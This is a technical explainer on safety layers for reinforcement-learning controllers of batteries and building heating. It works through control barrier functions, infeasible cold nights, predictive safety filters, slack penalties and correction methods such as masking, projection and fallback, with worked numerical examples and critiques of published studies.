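An unsafe start is the easiest of these failures to repair, because the same condition brings the system back toward the safe range. At a charge of 0.93 with a maximum of 0.90, h is −0.03. With $\gamma = 0.5$, h must be at least −0.015 after the next step, so the charge must fall to 0.915 or lower. With $\gamma = 1$, it must return to 0.90 or lower within that step. This works only if the battery can discharge that fast.

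The assumption about disturbances rules out some common noise models. Cosner and colleagues note that if a disturbance can be arbitrarily large, as with normally distributed noise, the system will eventually leave a bounded safe set. They therefore calculate the probability that it leaves within a fixed number of steps.

Careful papers state such assumptions alongside the claim. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026), which uses this condition for a drone and a ground vehicle, claims only "nominal one-step forward invariance" when the prediction is exact and a safe action is available. It does not claim recursive feasibility, which means that taking a safe action now ensures another will be available at the next step.

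### Finding the nearest safe action

When the policy proposes an action $u_{prop}$, the layer solves

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{prop}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h_i(f(x_k,u)) \ge (1-\gamma_i)\,h_i(x_k)\ \text{for every } i, \qquad u_{min}\le u\le u_{max},$$

together with any power limit. If the proposal already meets every constraint, the solution is the proposal itself. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, call this aim minimal interference: the layer corrects an action only when it has to, and by as little as possible. They gave each of two simulated patrol robots its own layer, in what they describe as the first use of such decentralised layers in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

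Making only minimal corrections affects the temperatures a building settles at. Mousavi and colleagues tested their three rooms from ten random starting points, with an allowed band of 25 to 30 °C. The original controller let the temperatures leave the band every time. With the safety layer, they always stayed within it, but all three drifted towards the lower limit. If a policy keeps proposing too little heat, minimal corrections hold the rooms near that limit.

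The problem is a quadratic program if every constraint is linear in the action, which is the case when h is linear in the state and the nominal model is linear in the action. Such a program is convex and has exactly one solution whenever at least one action meets the constraints, as Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*. The model may still be nonlinear in the state. In the three-room model, for example, the heat delivered is the valve opening multiplied by the difference between heater and room temperature. The constraint is linear in the valve opening because the layer has measured the room's temperature before it chooses the action.

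More generally, the constraints stay convex if the predicted h is a concave function of the action, meaning that its graph never curves upwards. Otherwise, the safe actions may form separate regions, and a solver might return a safe action that is not the nearest or fail to find one even though one exists. Equipment can also split the permitted actions into separate regions, as when a heat pump must either be off or run at 30 to 100% of its rated power. With one such device, the layer can solve the problem once with the heat pump off and once with it running, then keep the answer nearer to the proposed action.

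If each constraint involves only one device and permits a single range of settings, the solution reduces to clipping. The layer calculates each device's permitted range and moves any proposed setting outside it to the nearest end. A battery's charge limits work this way, so enforcing them takes a line of arithmetic instead of a solver.

Clipping is not enough when a constraint links two devices. Suppose a house may draw at most 5 kW and its uncontrolled loads use 1 kW. The policy proposes charging the battery at 3 kW and running the heat pump at 2.3 kW, which brings the total to 6.3 kW and exceeds the limit by 1.3 kW. If the layer measures distance in kilowatts, the nearest safe action reduces each device's power by 0.65 kW. If it uses CityLearn's units, in which actions are shares of battery capacity and of rated heat-pump power, the nearest safe action reduces the charging power of a 10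 kWh battery by 1.23 kW and the power of a 2.3 kW heat pump by only 0.07 kW. The designer should choose the units or weights deliberately, since they determine how the correction is split between the battery and the heating.

### A battery close to its maximum charge

Suppose a 10 kWh battery is at a charge of 0.85, with an allowed maximum of 0.90, and the policy proposes charging it at 3 kW for a one-hour step. Ignoring conversion losses, a full hour at that power would add 0.30 to the charge, but the battery would pass 0.90 after ten minutes and be full after thirty.

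The distance now is $h = 0.90-0.85 = 0.05$. After an hour at power $p$ it would be $0.05 - p/10$. The condition requires

$$0.05 - \frac{p}{10} \ge (1-\gamma)\times 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le 0.5\,\gamma \text{ kW}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the layer allows 0.5 kW, which brings the battery exactly to 0.90. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it allows 0.25 kW, which brings the battery to 0.875. If the policy goes on proposing 3 kW every hour, the charge develops as follows:

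| $\gamma$ | Power allowed in the first hour | Charge after 1 hour | Charge after 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 kW | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 kW | 0.875 | 0.897 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 kW | 0.855 | 0.867 |

### What a smaller γ buys and costs

Under the six assumptions, every permitted value of $\gamma$ gives the same guarantee. A smaller value is useful mainly when an assumption is slightly wrong. In the example, with $\gamma = 0.5$, the predicted charge after the first hour is 0.875, so a prediction error of 0.02 would not break the limit. With $\gamma = 1$, the predicted charge is 0.90, and any upward error would break the limit. But the protection from a smaller $\gamma$ fades, and after four hours of the same proposal the battery is only 0.003 from its limit. A small $\gamma$ therefore cannot replace a robustness margin, which keeps a fixed distance from the limit.

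A smaller $\gamma$ also makes corrections start earlier and more gently. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath, 2020) simulated a moving object steering around an obstacle, using MPC with the barrier condition at each planned step. The smallest gap between them was 1.48 at $\gamma = 0.1$ and 0.11 at $\gamma = 0.5$. With an ordinary constraint that the object must not enter the obstacle, the gap was zero, even when the controller planned 30 steps ahead. Turning early also took less control effort, 7.6 at $\gamma = 0.1$ compared with 8.8 at $\gamma = 0.5$.

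That kind of caution does little for a battery, which doesn't build up momentum as it approaches a limit, and it reduces how much energy the battery stores. Suppose the same 10 kWh battery is at 0.50 and the solar panels produce a surplus of 3 kW for two hours. With $\gamma = 1$ the battery stores 3 kWh in the first hour and 1 kWh in the second, which fills it to 0.90. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it stores 2 kWh and then 1 kWh, although charging at 3 kW in the first hour would have left it at 0.80, well within the limit. With $\gamma = 0.1$ it stores 0.76 kWh in total, and the rest of the surplus goes to the grid.

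A small $\gamma$ can also leave the layer with no action to choose. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a room at 20 °C with a minimum of 18 °C may fall no lower than 19.8 °C in the next hour. If the night is so cold that the room loses half a degree even at full heating, no action meets the condition, although the room is two degrees above its limit. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the room may fall to 19 °C, so full heating is enough for that hour. Zeng and colleagues describe the same trade-off between safety and feasibility, and consider how to select $\gamma$ automatically an open problem. For a battery with a reliable charge estimate, a $\gamma$ near 1 plus a small fixed margin will often leave less storage unused than a small $\gamma$.

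### When checking one step ahead is enough

With $\gamma = 1$, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so the condition requires only $h(x_{k+1}) \ge 0$. The next state must be within the limit, no matter how quickly the system is approaching it. Cosner and colleagues treat an ordinary state limit as this special case of the barrier condition. In Zeng and colleagues' simulations, the controller with $\gamma = 1$ followed almost the same path as the one with an ordinary distance constraint.

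At least one published safety layer for buildings is a one-step check. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *STEMS*, use what they call control barrier functions to protect batteries in a group of buildings, but their constraint has no $(1-\gamma)h(x_k)$ term. The layer calculates the charge after the proposed action and requires it to lie between the minimum and the maximum.

For a battery, checking one step ahead is enough. At any permitted charge, the layer can set the power to zero and keep the charge unchanged, so a safe action now always leads to a state that also has a safe action. The minor exception is a battery left idle at its minimum charge for weeks, because self-discharge will slowly take it below the limit.

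Many heating systems can't stop a change so quickly. In a house with underfloor heating, the heat pump warms a concrete slab, which then warms the room. In a simplified hourly model, the room gains a fifth of the temperature difference between slab and room and loses 0.7 °C to the outside, and an hour of full heating raises the slab by 3 °C:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + 0.2\,(S_k - T_k) - 0.7, \qquad S_{k+1} = S_k + 3u_k.$$

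Here $S$ is the slab temperature and $u$ is the heat pump's setting, from 0 to 1. The room is at 18.6 °C and must stay at or above 18 °C. The slab is at 20 °C.

The model predicts that the room will be at 18.18 °C after one hour, whatever the heat pump does, because heat added now reaches only the slab by then. The one-step check therefore approves every action, including switching the heating off. If the policy switches it off, the model predicts 17.84 °C for the following hour, again whatever the heat pump does, so the check then rejects every action.

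Lowering $\gamma$ makes the layer detect the problem earlier but gives it no action that would satisfy the condition, because $u_k$ does not appear in the prediction of $T_{k+1}$. Control theorists say that such a limit has a high relative degree. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Tan, Daş and colleagues, 2024) shows that the action does appear if the layer accurately simulates the whole interval, since a little of the heat reaches the room before the hour ends. With a heavy slab, though, the effect within an hour may be too small for even full heating to prevent the breach.

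One remedy is for the layer to predict further ahead. If it also predicts the room's temperature two hours from now, it can calculate that the heat pump must run at 26% or more in the first hour to keep the room at 18 °C. Predictive safety filters extend this idea. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes how they plan a backup path over several steps and allow an action only if that path ends in a set of states where the system can remain. A gradually rising limit, like the one for the office that must be warm by 08:00, has a similar effect because it requires the room to start warming before the deadline.

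Another remedy is to shrink the safe set until every state in it has a safe action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a safe action as one that keeps the system in the largest control-invariant set within the limits. That set excludes what the paper calls no-win states, where the system is still within the limits but a breach may be unavoidable. A room at 18.2 °C with a cold slab is such a state. Wang, Cohen and colleagues compute a set of this kind for a car on a race track. A faster car has to stay further from the edge because it needs more room to stop or turn. For the heated room, the equivalent is a minimum temperature that rises as the slab gets colder. Numerical methods can calculate such sets for models with a few state variables, but the computation required grows quickly as the designer adds rooms and heat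 stores.

### Between the checks

The induction proof covers only the moments at which the layer checks the state. If a battery charges at constant power throughout the hour, its charge stays between its starting and ending values, so it stays within the limits if both of those values do. But many inverters vary the power within the hour to follow the sun or the household's load. The battery in the example could charge at 3 kW for 20 minutes and then discharge at 0.75 kW for 40 minutes. Its average power would be the permitted 0.5 kW and it would end the hour at 0.90, but after 20 minutes it would have reached 0.95. Similarly, a room can overheat in a burst of sunshine and cool down before the next check.

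Tan and colleagues add a margin $\delta$ to the condition to cover the time between checks. It is large enough if

$$\delta \ge (\text{largest slope of } h)\times(\text{fastest possible change in the state})\times(\text{length of the step}).$$

Their remark that $\delta$ is typically small because sampling periods are short is true for robots but not for hourly building control. If a room can change by at most 1.5 °C an hour, hourly checks need a margin of 1.5 °C, which raises a minimum of 18 °C to 19.5 °C. Checks every 15 minutes need about 0.4 °C, and checks every minute need 0.025 °C. For a 10 kWh battery that can charge or discharge at 3 kW, the hourly margin is 0.30 of its capacity at each end. With $\gamma = 1$, a window from 0.10 to 0.90 would shrink to 0.40 to 0.60. These figures are for the worst case, and a designer who knows that the power will stay constant doesn't need the battery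 margin.

A designer can also accept small violations between checks. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the system stays in a slightly enlarged safe set if the error from holding an action between updates is small enough. Sampling more often reduces that error. Small violations may be acceptable for a charge window that exists only to slow ageing, but less so for a limit close to the point where the battery disconnects itself.

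For batteries, the easiest solution is usually to run the safety layer more often than the policy. A layer that checks every minute with $\gamma = 1$ would let the battery charge at the proposed 3 kW for ten minutes and then stop it at 0.90. The battery would store the same 0.5 kWh as with an hourly check, and the layer would detect any change in power within a minute. For a slow heating system, more frequent checks alone make matters worse, because a one-step check then predicts only one minute ahead. The designer should shorten the time between checks but keep predicting several hours ahead.

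## What to do when no available action is safe

Sometimes no action available to a safety layer satisfies every limit, a situation control engineers call infeasible. In buildings, the most common cause is room temperature. A battery near its limit can stop charging or discharging, but a heater already at full power can't heat the room any faster.

### A heater that is too small for the night

Take a room with a thermal resistance of 5 K/kW and a heat capacity of 4 kWh/K. The heater delivers at most 5 kW, it is −10 °C outside, and the room must not fall below 20 °C. Ignoring sunshine and heat from people and appliances, at 20 °C the room loses

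$$\frac{20-(-10)}{5} = 6 \text{ kW}.$$

Even at full power the heater falls 1 kW short, so the room starts to cool by about a quarter of a degree an hour, and no setting of the heater holds the limit. At full power the temperature follows

$$T(t) = 15 + (T_0-15)\,e^{-t/20},$$

with $t$ in hours and $T_0$ the starting temperature. The room would eventually settle at 15 °C, where it loses exactly 5 kW. A room that starts at 20 °C reaches 18 °C after about ten hours.

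Preheating the room to 22 °C before the cold arrives stores an extra 8 kWh of heat. Setting $T(t)=20$ with $T_0=22$ gives $t = 20\ln(7/5) \approx 6.7$, so the room falls below 20 °C about 6.7 hours into the cold instead of immediately. That is enough for a short cold spell but not for a cold week. An extra 1 kW electric heater would keep the room at 20 °C indefinitely.

### Controlled invariant sets

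At −10 °C outside, the temperatures from 20 °C up are not a control invariant set, also called a controlled invariant set, because the heater can't keep the room among them. Saoud and Arcak (2023), in *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems*, give a one-step test for the version that allows for disturbances. A set $K$ within the limits passes if

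$$\text{for every } x\in K \text{ there is an action } u \text{ with } f(x,u,d)\in K \text{ for every } d\in D,$$

where $D$ contains all the disturbances that the designer allows for, such as a range of outdoor temperatures.

Suppose the room's allowed band is 20 to 24 °C. If the outdoor temperature never falls below −5 °C, full heating can hold the room at 20 °C. If $D$ includes −10 °C, the room can cool towards 15 °C from anywhere in the band even at full heating, so the largest controlled invariant set is empty. A room at 22 °C is within its limits but will breach them after 6.7 hours if the cold lasts. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) proves that, in linear systems, disturbances can force a breach within a finite number of steps from any state outside the largest controlled invariant set.

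Saoud and Arcak also show that a set stays controlled invariant if the controller gains more actions or the disturbance range shrinks. A designer can therefore check the equipment before writing any software. For this room, the heater must be able to supply $(20 - T_{out})/5$ kW at the lowest outdoor temperature the layer is meant to handle. An air-source heat pump needs particular care because its maximum output falls as the outdoor air cools.

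It may be possible to hold a comfort band all year in a mild climate with adequate equipment. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, simulated eight zones in Morocco and certified that a learned policy would keep them between 20 and 26 °C. They first had to retrain the policy with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort. The policy in their main performance comparison left the band in 15.4% of time steps. The certificate is also incomplete, because its theorem requires the recorded temperatures to stay about one degree inside the band, and the paper reports only that they stayed within it.

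Such a set is hard to calculate for most buildings. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2024) points out that changing weather and occupancy make it difficult to avoid an overly cautious set. A set that allows for the worst night of the decade might exclude temperatures that are safe on most nights.

### Predictive safety filters act before the cold arrives

A predictive safety filter avoids calculating the whole set in advance by planning several steps ahead each time the policy proposes an action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, give the basic form. With a forecast $\hat d_i$ added for the weather, it is

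$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0-u_{prop}\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i,\hat d_i),\quad x_i \text{ within the limits},\quad x_N\in S_f.$$

As in MPC, the filter applies only $u_0$ and then plans again. The terminal set $S_f$ is a controlled invariant set that the designer has already found. It can be much smaller than the largest such set, because the plan only has to end inside it.

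If the model and forecast are exact, a valid plan at one step guarantees another at the next, because the filter can drop the action it has already applied and add one at the end that keeps the system in $S_f$. Wabersich and Zeilinger repeat this argument to show that the filter never becomes infeasible. The argument no longer holds if there is an unexpected disturbance or if a new forecast predicts a colder night than the last one did.

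In the example room, the temperature needed at the start of a −10 °C spell depends on how long the spell lasts:

| Length of cold spell | Lowest safe starting temperature |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 20.8 °C |
| 6 hours | 21.7 °C |
| 9 hours | 22.8 °C |
| 12 hours | 24.1 °C |

If the band's upper limit is 24 °C, preheating can't cover a 12-hour cold spell. For shorter spells, the filter has to act well before the cold starts. Suppose it is 0 °C outside until 22:00, −10 °C until 04:00 and then 0 °C again, and the policy keeps the room at 20 °C. Reaching 21.7 °C by 22:00 takes about 8.6 hours of full heating, so the filter must override the policy from about 13:25. This requires a forecast that extends to 04:00, more than 14 hours ahead.

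An eight-hour filter without a terminal set would act too late. At 17:00 it would still find a valid plan, because its forecast would cover only the first three hours of the cold. At about 17:35, more than four hours before the cold arrived, it would run out of valid plans. Even if the heater then ran at full power, the room would fall below 20 °C at about 01:35 and reach 19.4 °C by 04:00. A terminal set would help by requiring each plan to end with the room warm enough for the coldest spell the designer expects.

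Besides outdoor temperature, the filter needs forecasts of sunshine, heat from people and appliances, the heater's available output and any scheduled changes to the limits. The schedule alone can make a large difference. In the Brussels simulations by Liebeskind and colleagues, the standard controller had no forecast of when the comfort band would tighten. About half of its discomfort, 29.3 of 59.1 kelvin-hours, came in the two hours after a change in the band.

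Weather forecasts are less reliable than schedules. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (Shi and Jones, 2026) tested controllers with two levels of simulated forecast error. The settings imply typical outdoor temperature errors of about 1 and 2 °C for the later hours of a forecast. If the night in the example turns out to be −12 °C instead of −10 °C, a room preheated to 22 °C stays above its limit for 5.0 hours instead of 6.7.

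### What strict comfort bounds cost

Defining a limit as hard does not guarantee that it can be met. Liebeskind and colleagues compared soft and hard comfort bounds in MPC and in two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG. None of the controllers had a safety layer, so the study addresses how to state a limit but not how well a layer enforces it.

The soft versions used penalty weights of up to 2, and the hard versions were meant to allow no discomfort. For each test period, the researchers drew a comfort band centred on 22.5 °C that extended 0.5 to 3 °C either side when the house was occupied and 3 to 10 °C when it was empty. All controllers received exact forecasts, but the MPC received more of them. The table compares the hard versions with the soft ones at a weight of 2, averaged over three two-week test periods outside the summer.

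| Controller | Extra energy with hard bounds | Discomfort, soft (kelvin-hours) | Discomfort, hard (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 6.8% | 6.47 | 4.34 |
| SAC | 33% | 13.06 | 7.49 |
| DDPG | 30% | 14.29 | 12.65 |

The house could start too warm and had no cooling, so no controller could have kept the temperature within bounds at every step. The hard constraints were in effect soft constraints with very large penalty weights, 1,000 in MPC and 100 in the learning algorithms.

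Infeasibility explains only part of the remaining discomfort. An ordinary SAC controller with a fixed weight of 100 left 3.80 kelvin-hours of discomfort, so at most that much was unavoidable. At least 3.7 of the 7.49 kelvin-hours left by hard SAC, and at least 8.8 of the 12.65 left by hard DDPG, could therefore have been avoided. Hard DDPG did slightly better than soft DDPG, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between training runs. A fixed weight of 100 also worked better for DDPG, leaving 5.17 kelvin-hours, though it used 2.5% more energy than the hard version.

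The last few kelvin-hours took much more electricity to avoid. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one kelvin-hour took less than 1 kWh for the whole 192 m² house. Moving from a weight of 2 to the hard version took about 13 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided with MPC, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG. Using that much electricity may be worthwhile to keep a sick person's bedroom at 18 °C, but it is hard to justify to raise a living room from 21.9 °C to 22 °C.

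### A filter that enforces an energy budget

Some filters avoid infeasibility by leaving comfort out of their constraints. Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, simulated a bedroom whose heating had to respond to requests from the electricity grid, such as using 30% less energy than usual between 18:00 and 04:00. The filter limits how far the heating valve may open so that the room stays within its energy budget. When the request is to use less energy, a safe action is almost always available, because the room's heating uses none when the valve is closed. The room may get cold, but this doesn't violate the filter's constraints.

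The paper says that the filter guarantees full compliance. Let $B$ be the energy left in the budget and $n$ the number of steps left. The filter allows the average remaining energy per step, plus a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\text{energy allowed in this step} = \frac{B}{n}(1+\tau).$$

If the policy uses its full allowance with $n$ steps left, the remaining budget falls from $B$ to $B\left(1-\frac{1+\tau}{n}\right)$. In the last step, where $n=1$, this becomes $-\tau B$, so compliance requires $\tau$ to be zero in that step. If 2 kWh remain for four steps and $\tau$ stays at 0.2, the filter allows 0.60, 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40 kWh, for a total of 2.07 kWh, about 3% over the budget.

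The tolerance is a base value multiplied by a factor that depends on the room temperature and the electricity price. With the paper's settings, that factor lies between about 0.03 and 0.85, so the tolerance can reach zero only if the base value does. The paper says the base value shrinks towards the end of the period to ensure compliance, but gives no formula for it.

A more serious problem is that the printed budget formula leaves out the requested 30% reduction. It subtracts the energy already used from the usual energy use, so a filter built from it would hold the room to its usual consumption rather than 70% of it. The software may include the missing factor, but the published formulas do not guarantee compliance. The filter must also have an accurate prediction of how much energy a given valve opening will use. For requests to use more energy, the room must be able to use the required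 amount in the time left with the valve fully open.

The one-month results list comfort, energy and cost, but not how many requests each controller met:

| Controller | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 97.12 | 134.62 |
| Learned, no requests | 75.62 | 67.95 |
| Learned, with requests | 100.56 | 63.68 |
| Learned, with requests and filter | 103.56 | 69.02 |

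The filter added only 3% to discomfort and raised energy use by 8%. Most of the increase in discomfort came from responding to requests at all, which added 25 kelvin-hours. The filtered controller produced 45.5% less discomfort than simple rules over a three-day test, but 7% more over the month. The discomfort is mild because the researchers set the comfort band at 23.5 to 25 °C to make a well-insulated, sunny room need heating. Leaving temperature out of the filter would be much harder to defend if the limit were 18 °C for an elderly occupant.

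### Slack variables and ranked limits

The most common way to keep a layer's optimisation feasible is to add a slack variable $s \ge 0$, the amount by which the layer may break a limit. The layer then minimises the correction to the policy's action plus a penalty on the slack. It always finds a solution, but the solution depends on the penalty.

In the earlier example, the room is at 20 °C and the outside temperature is −10 °C. The table shows what different responses would do in the next hour if the policy proposes 2 kW of heat. The first two minimise $(u-2)^2 + \rho s^2$, with $u$ in kilowatts and $s$ in degrees.

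| Response | Heat applied | Room after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Squared slack, $\rho = 5$ | 2.9 kW | 19.2 °C |
| Squared slack, $\rho = 250$ | 5 kW | 19.8 °C |
| Least violation first | 5 kW | 19.8 °C |
| Fallback: full heating | 5 kW | 19.8 °C |
| Fallback: heating off | 0 kW | 18.5 °C |

If the penalty weight $\rho$ is low, the layer can choose an unsafe action even when a safe one exists. At 0 °C outside, the room needs 4 kW to stay at 20 °C, and the heater can supply it. With $\rho=5$, the layer applies only 2.5 kW and the room cools. Even with $\rho=250$, it applies 3.9 kW, which is slightly too little. A penalty proportional to $s$ instead of $s^2$ avoids this shortfall if its weight is high enough. Here, any weight above about 16 makes the layer apply exactly 4 kW. If the policy had proposed no heat, the weight would have to be twice as high, so the designer should set it for the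 worst proposal the policy could make.

Minimising constraint violations first, then distance from the policy's proposed action, removes the need to weight one against the other. Wabersich and Zeilinger describe a version with two optimisations. The first finds the smallest violation that any plan can achieve, whatever action the policy proposes. Among the plans with that violation, the second finds the one whose first action is closest to the proposal. If a safe plan exists, the smallest violation is zero and the result is the same as from the ordinary filter.

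The same method can rank several limits against each other. Suppose a house may draw 5 kW from the grid, its other loads use 3.3 kW, and the heat pump needs 2 kW of electricity to deliver 5 kW of heat. The total is 0.3 kW too high, and the battery is at its 10% floor. If the breaker limit ranks first, the minimum temperature second and the charge floor third, the layer discharges the battery at 0.3 kW and keeps the heat pump at full power. After an hour, a 10 kWh battery is at 7%. If the charge floor ranks above the minimum temperature, the layer must turn down the heat pump, and the room cools faster. The ranking is absolute, so the layer allows a large violation of a lower-ranked limit to avoid a tiny violation of a higher one. Small tolerances on the higher-ranked limits prevent the worst cases.

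Keeping the optimisation feasible doesn't ensure that the system returns to safety. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits gradually along the plan and add a barrier function at the end of it. Under their model, this makes the predicted violation shrink at each step until the ordinary filter works again. In the example room, no algorithm could return the room to safety until the weather improved, because even full heating leads to only 15 °C.

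### Fallback actions

A fallback action is the simplest response, and it also covers software failures such as a solver timeout. The right action depends on the limit at risk. Full heating suits a cold room but could trip an overloaded breaker, while zero power is usually right for a battery at a charge limit. Using one default for all cases, such as switching all equipment off, could make a cold room much colder.

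Predictive filters can fall back on their last valid plan. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) keeps following that plan when it can't find a new one, and switches to a simple safe controller when the plan runs out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a similar backup. But if the filter can't find a new plan because the night is colder than forecast, the old plan may include too little heating, and full heating power is the better choice.

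A designer can also use a fallback when the predictions are doubtful. The controller in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (2024) reverts to ordinary rule-based control when all its candidate plans are too uncertain. STEMS, the safety layer for groups of buildings, also has a fallback rule. Whichever fallback action the designer chooses, the layer should record every use of it. Frequent use might mean that the heater is too small, the limit is too strict or the model is wrong.

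### Kelvin-hour budgets

For comfort limits that don't protect health, the designer can decide in advance how much violation to accept. Shi and Jones let the user set a budget for the average violation, in kelvin-hours per 15-minute step. While the average is below the budget, their MPC gradually relaxes the comfort band to save energy. Once the average reaches the budget, the MPC goes back to a band slightly narrower than the original.

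They tested it in an occupied Swiss house, in three runs of six days each:

| Budget (kelvin-hours per step) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.0145 |
| 0.030 | 0.0278 |
| 0.050 | 0.0284 |

The last run stayed far below its budget because the weather was mild and the house hardly cooled even with almost no heating. In the same house, an ordinary MPC with slack weights of 50, 5 and 1 averaged 0.0057, 0.0155 and 0.0537. Those runs lasted only two days each and had different weather, but they illustrate that, unlike with a budget, a user who chooses a slack weight can't tell beforehand how much discomfort it will produce. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* instead budgets the share of time outside the band, which does not limit how cold the room gets.

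A kelvin-hour budget limits only the average. Over six days, 0.015 per step adds up to 8.6 kelvin-hours. The house could use all of that in one night by staying two degrees below the band for just over four hours. The controller also cannot keep to the budget when the heater is too small. The example room, starting at 20 °C with full heating, would accumulate 14.9 kelvin-hours in one 12-hour night at −10 °C.

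## Choosing a correction method and training the policy with it

When a proposed action fails the safety check, the layer must substitute another. Every method in this section sends the equipment only actions that pass the check, so all of them rely on the assumptions behind it. The methods differ in what the designer must supply, how well the building runs and how easily the policy learns.

The table applies them to the earlier Texas example, where the battery is at 0.30, the floor is 0.20, and the policy proposes −0.25.

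| Method | What runs | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | An action the policy picks from the safe ones only | The full set of safe actions at each step |
| Fixed rule | −0.10, the end of a precalculated range | A formula for the range |
| Projection (OptLayer) | −0.10, the nearest safe action | Constraints that an optimiser can handle |
| Replacement (SafeFallback) | The choice of a rule-based controller, perhaps 0 | A yes-or-no check and a controller that always passes it |
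| Another try (GiveSafe) | The policy's next proposal that passes | A yes-or-no check |

### Masking

Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose a policy gives a probability of 0.5 to discharging a quarter of the battery, 0.3 to leaving it idle and 0.2 to charging it by a quarter. If discharging is unsafe, the mask sets its probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. The layer has to test every available action at every step. Three devices with five settings each have 125 combinations, and ten have almost ten million.

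*Towards Safe Model-Free Building Energy Management using Masked Reinforcement Learning* applied masking to heating, cooling and battery control. The policy stayed within the safety rules while learning and cut costs by 6% compared with a rule-based controller. Some masks allow a small risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the mask blocked actions whose calculated risk exceeded 1% or 0.1%, and a simulated agent crossing a slippery grid still had a few accidents. Without a mask, the agent earned a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training.

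If actions are continuous, the mask can rescale the policy's whole range onto the safe range. The battery in the example may end the step anywhere from 0.20 to 0.90, so its safe actions run from −0.10 to 0.60. Rescaling turns a proposal $a$ between −1 and 1 into

$$\tilde a = -0.10 + \frac{a+1}{2}\times 0.70.$$

The proposal of −0.25 becomes 0.16, so a request to discharge makes the battery charge. The policy can learn this mapping, but the mapping changes with the battery's charge level. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires the two ranges to have the same centre. That prevents the reversal but shrinks the safe range to between −0.10 and 0.10, so the battery could charge by only a tenth of its capacity per step.

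### Fixed rules from steady-state physics

For a battery, a fixed rule is the clipping described earlier. In *Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Huo, Liu and colleagues (2024) derived a similar rule for cooling a house. They calculated the temperature the room would eventually settle at if the weather and cooling power stayed constant. The safety layer permits only cooling powers that would put this temperature within the comfort band, and replaces any other proposal with the nearest permitted power.

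The room from the previous section, with a thermal resistance of 5 K/kW, shows how such a rule works for heating. When it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at 5 °C per kilowatt of heat, so a band of 20 to 24 °C permits 4 to 4.8 kW. If the room behaves as a single store of heat and starts within the band, its temperature moves steadily towards that settling point and stays within the band. The temperature in a house with heavy walls can leave the band before it settles, for example when walls still hot from the afternoon keep warming the room. Huo and colleagues' model has separate temperatures for the house's air, walls, attic and contents, so their rule alone doesn't guarantee that the house stays within the band.

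The rule also rejects many harmless actions. With the heating off for an hour, the example room would cool from 23 °C only to 21.9 °C, but the rule would still require at least 4 kW. This prevents the controller from heating the room when electricity is cheap and letting it cool when electricity is expensive, which is often how it saves money.

In the simulation, the room stayed between 18 and 22 °C with the cooling always on. Huo and colleagues attribute this precise control to the layer's exact model parameters, which were the same as the simulated house's. The battery limits were only penalties in the reward. The printed limits on cooling power don't follow from the paper's steady-state equation, so a designer using the method should derive them again.

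### Projection, replacement and another try

OptLayer, a projection method first tested on a robot arm, solves the quadratic program described earlier to find the nearest safe action. *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) proposes two methods that need no optimiser.

SafeFallback checks the policy's proposed action and, if it fails, runs the action a simple rule-based controller would choose. GiveSafe instead rejects a failed proposal, penalizes the policy and asks for another until one passes. GiveSafe guarantees that any action it runs has passed the check, but it might never find one. If one random proposal in a thousand passes, it needs a thousand tries on average. Because the building's state doesn't change between tries, a trained policy without random exploration would keep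 proposing the same rejected action. GiveSafe therefore needs a limit on the number of tries and a fallback action when used in a building.

Ceusters and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated site with a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, heat and battery storage, solar panels and a wind turbine. The layer had to keep heat production close to demand. The score combines energy cost with the mismatch between heat supply and demand:

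| Controller | Score before training | Score after training | Heat mismatch after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 35.5% | 100% | 21.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 10.4% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 10.0% |

The baseline of 100% is the unprotected learner after 15 simulated years of training. It is not the best possible controller, and its heat mismatch of 21% means it is not safe. Each score is the baseline's losses divided by the controller's losses, so a score of 35.5% means losses 2.8 times as high as the baseline's.

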